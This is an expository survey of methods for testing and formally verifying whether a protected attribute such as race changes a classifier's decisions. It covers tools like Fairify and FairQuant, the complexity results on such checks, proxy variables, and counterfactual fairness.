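A single pair of inputs that differ only in race but get different decisions disproves the claim that race is never a cause, so many tools search for such a pair instead of relying on chance. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes two early examples. Aequitas starts with random inputs and finds those where changing the protected attribute changes the output. It then makes small changes to their other features, favouring the features that have led to the most such inputs so far. SG uses a local explanation to work out which conditions led to an output, then uses a solver to generate inputs that meet different conditions.

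The paper's method, ADF, uses the model's gradients to guide its search, so it requires white-box access. Changing race can reverse a decision only if the original and altered applications fall on opposite sides of the model's cut-off, so ADF moves towards the cut-off and looks for such pairs there. *MAFT* (2024) adapts the approach to black-box access. It sorts the data into clusters, takes starting points from each cluster in turn, and keeps altering each one until it finds a pair or reaches a limit. In September 2026, *FairLint-DL* still divided the field into black-box and white-box generators. Its tool builds on the white-box methods and runs inside a code editor so that developers can find problems early.

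Du and Chen direct the search towards features that interact with the protected attribute. In census data, for example, the effect of age on a neural network's output varied with marital status much more than with education. Their tool, CausalFT, estimates from the training data which feature the protected attribute affects most, and makes sure that feature also varies during the search. It improved the results of existing generators in 1,209 of 1,296 experiments. However, CausalFT counts pairs as discriminatory even when they also differ in this second feature. If a pair differs in both age and marital status, the tester still has to change age alone to find out whether age mattered.

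Directed searches can find cases that random tests miss. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, examined 25 small neural networks. They first drew 100 records in each of 100 rounds and changed the protected attribute at random. For four networks trained on bank-client data, changing age this way never changed the output. They then used a search that runs a network on a real record, tracks the conditions that determine the path of the calculation, and uses a solver to find a different age that would lead to another path. For each of the four networks, this search found a pair of records that differed only in age but got different outputs. One likely reason the random tests missed such pairs is that each test tried only one other age.

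The same search found that race could change the output of all 12 networks trained on census data. But for a network trained on German Credit, it tried 1,500 inputs and found none for which changing sex changed the output. Fairify, a tool that divides the input domain into parts and uses a solver on each, found one for the same network. So a search may find nothing because it didn't try the right inputs.

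Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measured how often this happens. They trained models of 50 small decision trees each, and used a solver that covers all inputs to calculate the exact share for which changing the protected attribute could change the output. They then ran four testing tools on each model for an hour. AFT, the newest, guides its search with a decision tree that imitates the model. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the most promising inputs. The table shows how many affected inputs each tool found.

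| Data and protected attribute | Share of inputs affected | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law students, race | 0.09% | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| German Credit, gender | 2.19% | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.85% | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 | 98 |

One table in the paper lists age as the attribute for law students and COMPAS, but its running times match those for race elsewhere in the paper.

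All four tools correctly found no cases for race in the census model. AFT and SG also found none in the law-student model, but they were wrong, since Themis found 75 there by random sampling. A tester with only AFT's results could not have told the two models apart. Choosing the tool with the best overall record would not have avoided this mistake, because AFT found the most cases on average across all the experiments.

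### What to do with the pairs

Developers can use the pairs to retrain a model, but this may only make the problem rarer. Huang and colleagues examined a census model whose output changed for 9.33% of sampled records when they altered protected attributes. The rate fell to between 1.00% and 2.61% in three versions retrained on discriminatory examples, but the search still found at least one pair for each version.

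A lower average disadvantage can also hide a larger disadvantage for a few people. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, 2025) uses the statistics of extreme events to estimate the worst disadvantage that anyone suffers solely because of a protected attribute. Common methods for reducing bias lowered the average disadvantage but significantly increased the worst disadvantage in 35% of cases.

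Akash and colleagues use the pairs to describe the cases in which a protected attribute changes the output. Their tool, Remi, labels each pair according to whether the two outputs agree, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. For the example lender, the tree would show that race changes the decision for applicants with a good record and low income. In one test, changing the recorded sex altered a rule-based program's output for 206 of 6,908 people in the COMPAS data, and a tree with two levels of questions identified all 206.

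A lender could use such rules to send affected applications to a human reviewer. When Akash and colleagues tried this with neural networks, it reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. The rules come from pairs the tool has already found, so they may not cover cases the search missed.

### Possible inputs or real applicants?

Testers also have to decide where their inputs should come from. Sampling evenly from all possible inputs can waste most of the tests on people who will never apply. Suppose again that race matters under only one combination of 20 yes-or-no features, but 1% of the lender's applicants have that combination. A tester who sampled real applicants would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of finding the problem, instead of 3.1 million. But if nobody with that combination had applied yet, testing past applicants would never reveal the problem.

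Themis can sample from an operational profile, an estimate of the inputs a program will receive in use, instead of sampling evenly from all possible inputs. Galhotra and colleagues call the result an apparent discrimination score. Themis reports no confidence level for this score, because the score is only as reliable as the developers' estimate of who will apply.

Directed searches may also construct unrealistic inputs. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that white-box methods often fail to produce natural examples. A newer tool, LIMI, uses a generative model that learns to produce inputs resembling the data. Realistic examples are more persuasive to a lender deciding whether to fix a model, but a search limited to them could miss an unusual applicant whom the model treats differently because of race.

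Changing only one entry can make a record contradictory. In the census data, changing only a married man's sex produces a woman whose relationship is "husband". Akash and colleagues therefore change "husband" to "wife" as well. The two records then differ in two entries, so if the output changes, either sex or the relationship entry could be responsible.

Excluding such contradictions from the domain can leave no two applicants who differ only in race, for example if white applicants and all others live in separate neighbourhoods. If the domain contains no female husbands or male wives, a model could approve every husband and reject every wife and still satisfy the formal claim that sex is never a cause.

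## Proving that no input is affected

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried because it deals with whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a lender awards one point for each $1,000 of income and half a point for being white, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. It approves everyone who earns $50,000 or more, whatever their race, and rejects everyone who earns less than $49,500. Simple arithmetic proves this for every income in those ranges. Formal verification does the same kind of reasoning by computer for models too complicated to work through by hand. It requires white-box access because it works from the model's rules or weights rather than a sample of its outputs.

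### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights and adds them up. In a common design, it passes on the total if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give the example of a tiny network that screens job applicants. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience y from 0 to 5, and gender g, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. It calculates

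h₁ = max(0, 2s + 0.5g + 1.2y),

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4y),

output = 0.2h₁ − h₂,

and accepts the applicant if the output is above 0. With a score of 1 and three years of experience, a woman gets an output of 0.12 and a man gets −0.48, so gender decides the case.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, present a tool that looks for such pairs without running the network on one applicant after another. It describes two copies of the network to a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions. The conditions are that

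- every feature stays within its permitted range;
- both copies receive the same value for every feature except the protected attribute;
- the protected attribute differs between the copies; and
- one copy's output is above 0 and the other's is below 0.

For the hiring network, s = 1 and y = 3 would be a valid answer. If the solver proves that no values meet all the conditions, then changing only the protected attribute never changes a decision in the domain. If the solver runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

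Most tools for verifying neural networks instead check robustness, which is whether small changes to one given input could change the output. Kim and colleagues explain that extending such a tool to the whole domain rarely works, because it would have to prove that the network makes the same decision for everybody, which is false for any useful model. Using two copies of the network avoids this problem because the solver compares each applicant only with their own counterpart.

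The search is difficult because each neuron can either be active or output 0, so n neurons can lead to 2<sup>n</sup> cases. Biswas and Rajan gave a standard solver 30 hours for each of 25 networks, and it reached an answer for only one. Fairify therefore breaks the problem into smaller parts.

1. It divides the domain into regions by splitting features such as age into ranges. For census data, this gives 16,000 regions.
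2. In each region, it works out the highest total that each neuron could reach. If that total is never positive, the neuron always passes on 0, so Fairify deletes it.
3. It gives the solver two copies of the smaller network and up to 100 seconds.
4. If the solver doesn't finish, Fairify also deletes neurons that stayed at 0 in 1,000 simulated inputs and had unusually small values, then tries again.

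In the hiring network, consider applicants with an interview score of 4 or 5 and no experience. The total for h₂ is at most −0.2 × 4 + 0.7 = −0.1, so h₂ is always 0 and Fairify could delete it. That leaves 0.2h₁, which is positive for all of them. The network therefore accepts all these applicants, both men and women, and Fairify doesn't need to do any more work on this region.

A counterexample in one region disproves the claim for the whole domain. A proof for the whole domain requires a proof for every region.

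### Results for 25 networks

The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. Some came from earlier research and others from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models. Fairify ran for about half an hour on each network and found counterexamples for 19. Biswas and Rajan then ran it for an hour on each of the other six, using smaller regions, and found counterexamples for three more. Whether the last three had any counterexamples remained unknown.

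Fairify therefore did not certify any of the 25 networks over its whole domain. The paper counts a network as "verified" once the tool reaches any definite answer, and every definite answer was a counterexample. Race was the protected attribute for the 12 networks trained on census data. Fairify found that race could change the output of ten of these and reached no definite answer for the other two.

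It proved the claim for many regions. For one credit-risk network, it certified 199 of 201 regions, but in each of the other two it found a pair of applicants who differed only in sex and got different results. For one of the unsettled census networks, it processed 21 regions in an hour, certifying 15 and leaving six undecided, with thousands remaining.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (December 2025) also compares two copies of a network, but with other solvers. It describes the copies as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It checks the property for every pair of protected values, and the solvers return either a certificate or a counterexample.

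### Calculating with ranges

A faster approach is to calculate ranges that are certain to contain the exact values, instead of the values themselves. This is a form of abstract interpretation. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) used it in a tool called Libra, which analyses regions of the domain separately so that many processors can share the work. Libra's guarantees are definite for the regions it certifies, and it measures the regions where it finds bias. An earlier method with definite guarantees, for other definitions of fairness, had worked only on networks with two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output). Libra can analyse larger networks, but according to Kim and colleagues it takes several hours on one with 20 hidden neurons.

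FairQuant, Kim and colleagues' own tool, calculates one range of outputs for each group. For the hiring network, the ranges are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both include 0, so they don't show whether the outputs are positive or negative. FairQuant then divides the domain at the feature that seems to influence the output most, the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Everyone in this region gets a positive output, so FairQuant certifies it. The region contains 12 of the 30 possible pairs of a man and a woman, or 40% of the domain. FairQuant also certifies the region where the score is 3, which is another 20%.

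Checking the 12 remaining pairs by hand shows that gender changes the decision in six of them. No sound method could therefore certify more than 80% of the domain, even by dividing it further.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including Fairify's 25. The table shows the lowest and highest share of inputs that FairQuant certified.

| Data and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Share certified |
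|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18 to 300 | 83.65% to 96.44% |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9 to 124 | 32.67% to 99.80% |
| Census, gender | 12 | 10 to 200 | 19.12% to 91.13% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 97.27% to 98.23% |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks. It found nine for the network with a certified share of 99.80%, where Fairify had found none in half an hour. That network's domain contains more than 435 trillion possible applicants, so the 0.19% that FairQuant left undecided amounts to over 800 billion.

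The COMPAS results are the most informative about race. FairQuant took 101 seconds to determine whether race changes the prediction for every possible input to the network with 10,000 hidden neurons. It certified that race makes no difference for 97.59% of inputs and proved that it changes the prediction for the other 2.40%. The COMPAS networks have only six input features, compared with 20 for German Credit, which probably helped. Since the tool was powerful enough to check every input, the network failed certification because race does affect some of its predictions.

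### Decision trees and forests

A single decision tree is much easier to check. It uses a series of questions to sort applicants into endpoints called leaves, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same decision. To find out whether race ever matters, a program can compare each approving leaf with each rejecting leaf. If the conditions for reaching the two leaves conflict only over race, some pair of applicants who differ only in race gets different decisions.

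The first example lender approves applicants with a good record who also have a high income or are white. A tree for this policy needs only four leaves, two approving and two rejecting, so there are four pairs to compare. The approving leaf "good record, low income, white" and the rejecting leaf "good record, low income, not white" differ only in race, so race affects some decisions. In general, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of leaves, not with the number of possible applicants.

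Forests are harder because many trees vote, and every combination of leaves can matter. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) starts with an analysis that returns a set of boxes, each defined by a range for every feature. Together, the boxes contain every input whose prediction could change with the protected attribute, and possibly some others, so any input outside them is certain to be unaffected. A second algorithm describes the area outside the boxes in short rules, starting with the simplest, so a user can stop it early and still rely on the rules found so far. With such a rule, a lender might guarantee that gender never affects the prediction for customers who earn more than $4,000 a month.

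Calzavara and colleagues applied the method to forests of 5 to 13 trees, each at most five or six questions deep, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the share of inputs inside the boxes, for real people left out of the training data and for 100,000 random inputs.

| Dataset | Real people | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.3% to 1.4% | 11.3% to 34.8% |
| German Credit | 23.0% to 37.5% | 34.9% to 48.6% |
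| Health | 0.8% to 2.0% | 2.7% to 25.9% |

These are upper limits because the boxes may be too large. The columns still differ widely. For one census forest, the analysis cleared 99.7% of real people but only about 65% of random inputs.

A forest can still pass, as Zhao and colleagues showed with a census model of 50 small trees. Their exact result of 0% for race amounts to a proof that race does not change the model's prediction on any input in the domain. Trees have an advantage here because a tree that does not split on race cannot respond to it.

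### How hard the check can be

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines fairness for a scheme in which a regulator certifies a bank's software. If the regulator makes no exceptions and race is the only sensitive variable, this definition is the same as independence from race. The paper proves that checking it is co-NP-complete, so no tool is likely to be fast for every model.

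A problem is in the class co-NP if a "no" answer can always be confirmed quickly with the right evidence. Here the evidence is a pair of applications that differ only in race and get different decisions. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of them, and an efficient method for one would yield an efficient method for all.

To prove that the race check is this hard, Chockler and Halpern start from a problem already known to be co-NP-complete. Given a logical formula φ with variables x₁ to x<sub>n</sub>, the problem is to decide whether φ is valid, meaning true for every combination of values. From any such formula, one can construct a lender that

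- approves every white applicant; and
- approves any other applicant if φ is true of their features x₁ to x<sub>n</sub>.

Changing an applicant's race changes the decision exactly when φ is false for their other features. Race therefore never matters if and only if φ is valid. For example, if φ is "x₁ or not x₁", the lender approves everyone. If φ is "x₁ or x₂", race decides the outcome for anyone with neither feature. A fast method for checking whether race ever matters to any given lender could therefore also quickly check whether any given formula is valid. This holds even with a single protected attribute that has only two values.

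Checking one applicant is easy by comparison, as long as there are few combinations of protected values to try. Chockler and Halpern therefore expect certification to be manageable, because the regulator can check a large number of applicants. They point out that a system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible inputs, far more than it will ever have applicants, and argue that only the combinations found in real applicants are important. That is a reasonable position for a regulator, but checking those applicants shows only that race did not matter for them, which does not prove that it never matters.

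The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular models can be much easier, as FairQuant's 101 seconds shows. The difficulty also depends on the type of model. The table gives results from Bassan and colleagues for three questions about race. "Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
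| Did race decide this case? | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Is race absent from every sufficient reason for this decision? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
| Is race absent from every sufficient reason for every decision? | Easy | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

The last question is whether race is globally redundant, which means that the decision is independent of race. This can be hard to check even for a linear model, in which each feature adds or subtracts points. Suppose that all the features are yes-or-no, being white adds r points and the cut-off is t. Race matters if some combination of the other features adds up to at least t − r but less than t. Finding such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. With many features and large, irregular weights, there may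 be no quick way to tell whether one exists. The problem becomes easy if a feature such as income can take any value in a wide range, because the total can then take any value in a range too.

For neural networks, it is harder to show that race is redundant in one decision than in all of them. The problem for one decision is in Π<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, which computer scientists believe contains harder problems than co-NP, the class of the problem for all decisions. A paired test is easy, but it answers only the question in the first row of the table. To show that race appears in none of the sufficient reasons for the same decision, a program has to consider every set of the applicant's features that includes race. For each set, it must check whether those features guarantee the decision and whether they would still do so without race, which means reasoning about all possible values of the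 remaining features.

By Darwiche and Hirth's second theorem, the program can check the whole model with a single search for a pair of inputs that differ only in race and get different decisions.

### Explanations that hold most of the time

One way around the difficulty is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) set a threshold, δ, for the graded measure described earlier, which is how often decisions stay the same when some features are fixed and the others are redrawn. If the average over all inputs is at least δ, the set of fixed features is a global δ-sufficient reason. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that when the inputs come from a fixed dataset, a program can find a minimal set of this kind in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and forests. The program starts with all the features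 in the set and repeatedly removes the one that matters least, stopping when any further removal would take the average below δ.

When δ is below 1, such a set can leave out race even though race decides some cases. For the first example lender, the credit record and income preserve the decision 87.5% of the time, and so do the credit record and race. If δ is 0.85, each pair is a minimal explanation of the model, and only one includes race. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, but there is only one when δ is 1.

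Setting δ to 1 would not be enough if the inputs came from a dataset. The calculation compares each record only with records that share its values for the fixed features. If no two records differ only in race, a set that leaves out only race gets an average of 1, even for a lender that approves only white applicants. A proof must also cover the combinations missing from the data, which brings back the original difficulty.

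### Why trained networks fail near the cut-off

In the points example at the start of this section, race decides the outcome for anyone who earns at least $49,500 but less than $50,000. Reducing the bonus for white applicants would narrow this band but not eliminate it. With a bonus of a thousandth of a point, the band would still be a dollar wide. If incomes can take any value, only a bonus of exactly zero makes the decisions independent of race.

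Much the same applies to a neural network, whose output changes gradually with features such as income. If it accepts some applicants of each race and rejects others, there will usually be incomes at which the output crosses the cut-off. For race never to matter, the output must cross it at exactly the same income for every race, whatever the values of the other features. Ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps to fit the data, and nothing in that process makes these incomes match exactly. This would explain why FairQuant certified over 90% of the domain for many networks and still found counterexamples for every one.

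A restricted domain helps only if it keeps applicants away from the cut-off. If the lender's form recorded income in whole thousands of dollars, nobody could fall between $49,500 and $50,000, and race would never change a decision despite the bonus. But restricting the domain to a particular kind of applicant may not help. Biswas and Rajan ran two sets of checks on narrower groups, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. They found counterexamples for 21 of the 25 networks in one set and 22 in the other, and still certified none of the networks.

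A model is easiest to certify when it cannot use race. If a network has no input for race, or every weight on that input is exactly zero, changing race cannot affect the output. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the first layer of weights, however large the rest of the network is.

### Training a network to keep the property

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) propose a way to train networks that have an input for the protected attribute. They start with a network that a verifier has certified, then try to train it without introducing any dependence on that attribute.

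The starting networks have 124 hidden neurons and random weights close to zero. Fairify certified all six over their whole domains, in 2 to 38 minutes, whereas it had certified none of the 25 trained networks. But these six had not learned anything. The starting network was right 75.4% of the time on the census data and 68.0% on the health data. In the versions of those datasets that Calzavara and colleagues used, the more common outcome accounts for 75% and 68% of people, respectively. A network could therefore do about as well by giving everyone the same answer, in which case its answers could not depend on race.

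During training, Zhang and Sun randomly change the protected attribute in the records, a technique called randomised response. If there are k categories, each record keeps its true value with probability

p = e<sup>γ</sup> / (e<sup>γ</sup> + k − 1),

and otherwise gets one of the others at random. With two racial categories and γ = 1, for example, 73% of records would keep their true race. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that certain changes to the weights, which could make the network depend on race, average out to zero.

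Their theorem is that, under this condition, the updated network "is expected to be individually fair". But updates can average zero without each being zero. The proof also uses an approximation that holds for small steps, and the paper gives only a limit on how often updates stray by more than a chosen amount. Even a tiny remaining influence of race could decide a case close to the cut-off. Zhang and Sun nevertheless conclude that training preserves the guarantee for every input, and they do not report running Fairify on the finished networks.

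When the networks trained with this method were tested on held-out data, changing the protected attribute never changed a prediction in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, changing race left 96.64% of census predictions and 90.11% of COMPAS predictions unchanged. The method reduced accuracy negligibly for race in the census data, from 83.30% to 83.24%, but more for COMPAS, from 72.53% to 67.75%. These are good results for a training method, but the tests don't cover every possible input, so a lender that wanted a proof would still need to run a verifier on the final network.

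The largest network in each study depends on what counts as certified.

| Work | Largest network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Rajan | 318 neurons | Counterexample found |
| Kim and colleagues | 10,000 hidden neurons | Race has no effect on 97.59% of inputs and changes the prediction for the rest |
| Zhang and Sun, before training | 124 hidden neurons | Fairify certified the whole domain |
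| Zhang and Sun, after training | About 8.4 million weights | Guarantee rests on the training method |

Only the third row shows a verifier's proof that covers a whole domain, and the network in that row was not yet useful. The 50-tree census model is a better example of a trained model that passed. All of these models are far smaller than large language models, which have billions of weights.

### What a proof takes for granted

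A proof applies only to inputs within the stated ranges. Biswas and Rajan took the ranges from training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week in the census data, so a certificate from Fairify would not cover someone who reported 110 hours. The ranges can also include unlikely cases. In one of Fairify's counterexamples for race, the two people were 89 years old and worked 59 hours a week. A lender could narrow the ranges to exclude them, which would make a proof easier to obtain, but the proof would cover fewer people.

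A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not usually use. In the hiring network, a woman with an interview score of 1 and no experience gets an output of 0.4, so the network accepts her. A man with the same record gets exactly 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the network rejects him. But standard double-precision arithmetic cannot store 0.2 or 0.7 exactly, so his computed output is 0.5 − 0.49999999999999994, which is just above 0, and the network accepts him too. Gender therefore changes the decision in exact arithmetic but not in double precision, and in another network the reverse could happen. The conditions that Fairify gives its solver would miss this pair even in exact arithmetic, because they require one output above 0 and the other below 0, and the man's output is exactly 0.

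Finally, the model in use has to be the one the proof covers. Retraining a network, rounding its weights to save memory, or moving the cut-off produces a different model. Suppose the points lender records income in whole thousands. Race never matters with a cut-off of 50 points, but with a cut-off of 50.5 the lender would approve white applicants who earn $50,000 and reject everyone else who earns the same.

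Fairify can change the model it checks. When it deletes neurons because they stayed at 0 in simulations, the smaller network may not always behave like the original, and any proof applies to the smaller one. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the smaller network instead of the original. Since Fairify deletes different neurons in different regions, this could mean running many small networks and sending each applicant to the one for their region.

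## Proxies: when race is not an input but still shapes the decision

Deleting race from a model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee that its decisions are independent of race. It makes it easy to certify that the model does not use race directly, but other inputs, such as ZIP code, can still act as proxies for race. Most US lenders already leave race out, because they generally may not ask about it.

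The trouble is that other inputs can carry the same information. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender that looks only at their postcode.

| Postcode | White applicants | Other applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 475 | 25 | Approve |
| South | 25 | 475 | Reject |

The lender approves 95% of white applicants and 5% of the others. A lender that used only race, approving every white applicant and no one else, would make the same decision in 950 of the 1,000 cases. Yet no paired test would find a difference, and a verifier would immediately certify the model.

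A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes how a bank could unintentionally build a model that uses postcode as a proxy for skin colour. The bank trains a system on twenty years of loans, with no record of skin colour, and the system learns that postcode predicts who will have trouble repaying.

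A proxy can also be a combination of inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which reveals it through many small clues. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of white and non-white applicants. Half of the white applicants rent in the North and half own homes in the South, while half of the non-white applicants own homes in the North and half rent in the South. Half the applicants in each region are then white, and so are half the renters and half the owners. A check of one feature at a time would pass both region and home ownership, even though together they reveal exactly who is white. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) calls a single revealing feature a simple proxy and a revealing set a complex proxy, and proposes a numerical check for simple proxies.

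To identify a proxy, a reviewer needs facts that are not in the model, such as where people of each race live. If everyone in the North were white and nobody in the South were, "approve the North" and "approve white applicants" would give every real applicant the same decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) states more generally that whenever background knowledge makes one variable a proxy for a protected one, one can construct two decision processes that are equivalent given that knowledge, one of which is biased. If the background knowledge does not mention the protected variable, there are no proxies.

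Deleting every proxy along with race is seldom practical. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who warn that this often removes "criteria that hold demonstrable and justifiable relevance". Credit scores are an example. According to Sharma, they clearly differ between demographic groups, but people in the industry have agreed that using them does not raise a risk of disparate treatment.

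### Three claims about race

Someone who says that race plays no part in a lender's decisions could mean any of the following:

- The race field has no effect. Changing the entry for race, and nothing else, never changes the decision.
- Race has no effect through any path. The decision would have been the same if the applicant had been of another race, even allowing for everything else that would then have been different, such as their address or income.
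- Race has no effect except through allowed variables. An allowed variable is one on which a decision may depend although it is correlated with race.

A path is a chain of causes, such as race affecting where someone lives and their postcode affecting the decision. The claim about the race field concerns only the program, and is the one that paired tests and formal proofs address. The claims about paths and allowed variables also concern the applicants' lives. The postcode lender has no race field, so the field has no effect. But if race affects where people live, for example because of segregated housing, it affects the lender's decision through a path. Whether the lender satisfies the claim about allowed variables depends on whether postcode is one of them.

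### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the claim that race has no effect through any path into a formal definition. It requires a structural causal model, which links the variables through structural equations. Some of the variables are background factors, U, which nobody observes and which race does not cause. If A is race, X is everything else that is known about a person and Ŷ is the prediction, the model is counterfactually fair if

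P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every person, every outcome y and every other race a′. In words, given what is known about this person, the prediction has the same probabilities under their actual race and under any other.

Suppose that income is $40,000, plus $10,000 for white people, plus background factors U that differ from person to person. A lender approves anyone who earns at least $50,000. To check its decision on an applicant who is not white and earns $45,000, an analyst would

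1. infer the background factors, which are worth $5,000 to this applicant;
2. change the applicant's race to white, leaving the background factors alone;
3. recompute everything that race affects, which raises the income to $55,000; and
4. run the lender's model on the result and compare the decisions.

The lender rejected the real applicant but would approve the hypothetical one, so its decision is not counterfactually fair, even though it does not use race as an input.

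Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction based only on things race does not cause is counterfactually fair. The lender could therefore approve everyone whose background factors are worth at least $5,000. This would mean approving white applicants who earn at least $55,000 and all others who earn at least $45,000. But the lender would then need to know each applicant's race, and it would fail the paired test because someone who earns $50,000 would be refused if they were white and approved if they were not.

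| Lender's rule | Race field has no effect | Race has no effect through any path | Race has no effect except through income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $50,000 for everyone | True | False | True |
| At least $55,000 if white, $45,000 if not | False | True | False |

The two rules give opposite results on every claim. Sharma writes that disparate treatment is generally defined as using demographic information or proxies to make decisions. By that definition, a lender could commit disparate treatment in order to be counterfactually fair.

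Deleting race from a model's inputs can introduce unfairness where there was none. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer cannot observe how aggressively people drive, but it knows that aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car will charge them too much. Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is U + A, where U is their aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and their accident rate is U. If U has a variance of 1 and half of all drivers belong to the group, the best linear prediction from car preference alone is 0.8 units higher for a member than for an equally aggressive non-member. An insurer that also knew each driver's race could subtract A and recover U exactly.

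Kusner and colleagues also applied the definition to a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex had affected all of these measures, so no observed input was safe to use. Instead, they assumed that each student's unobserved knowledge also affected all of these measures, and based their predictions on estimates of that knowledge. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. The model that left out race and sex was not counterfactually fair with respect to race, but Kusner and colleagues tested this by assuming their own causal model was true. The experiment therefore illustrates the method but does not establish how race affects law students' grades.

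### Which paths are acceptable?

Counterfactual fairness, which requires that race or sex have no effect through any path, can be too strict. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. But women had applied to more competitive departments, and once researchers adjusted for this, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that if nothing affects both sex and the other variables here, counterfactual fairness requires equal admission rates for men and women. Berkeley would therefore fail the requirement even if every department had ignored sex.

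Kusner and colleagues suggest a path-specific version for such cases. The analyst changes the applicant's sex but not their choice of department, so that only the remaining paths can alter the decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls an allowed variable such as department choice a resolving variable. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

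To claim that race has no effect on a decision except through allowed variables, someone has to decide which variables to allow. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) includes a causal graph of university admissions, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In it, race affects the outcome through the applicant's choice of department, qualifications, hobbies and address. Each of these four variables could be allowed or not, which gives 16 versions of the claim. A model may satisfy some versions and fail others, so a certificate would have to list the variables it allows.

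Unresolved discrimination reflects what Kilbertus and colleagues call a sceptical viewpoint, which treats every path as suspect unless there is a justification for it. They also describe a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path except those through variables that someone has designated as proxies. A prediction R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′,

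where do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p by intervention. One advantage is that people can at least imagine changing a name or a postcode, whereas whether anyone could change a person's race is disputed.

If the proxy does not affect any other input, the lender can leave it out. Otherwise the lender has to cancel the proxy's influence, which may mean using the proxy. Suppose that living in the North raises a person's income by $5,000 because there are better jobs nearby. A lender that deletes postcode but uses income still rewards people for living in the North. It can remove this advantage by subtracting $5,000 from northern applicants' incomes, but it needs their postcodes to do so.

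The lender cannot find the right amount to subtract by comparing average incomes in the North and the South. Race may affect both where people live and what they earn, so the difference between the averages mixes the effect of the postcode with other effects of race, and the lender needs a causal model to separate them.

### Why data cannot settle the question

The same data can fit one causal model in which race affects a decision and another in which it does not. Suppose half of white applicants and half of all others have high incomes, and a lender approves exactly those who do. In the first model, race never affects anyone's income, so the lender is counterfactually fair. In the second, a different race would have switched each person's income between high and low, and so reversed the lender's decision. Both models predict the same incomes and approvals in each group. They would also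 predict the same results from an imaginary experiment that assigned race at random, because the experiment would show each person's income under only one race. The second model is absurd as an account of society, but rejecting it requires knowledge of society beyond these data. A milder version, in which race raises some people's incomes and lowers others', is harder to dismiss.

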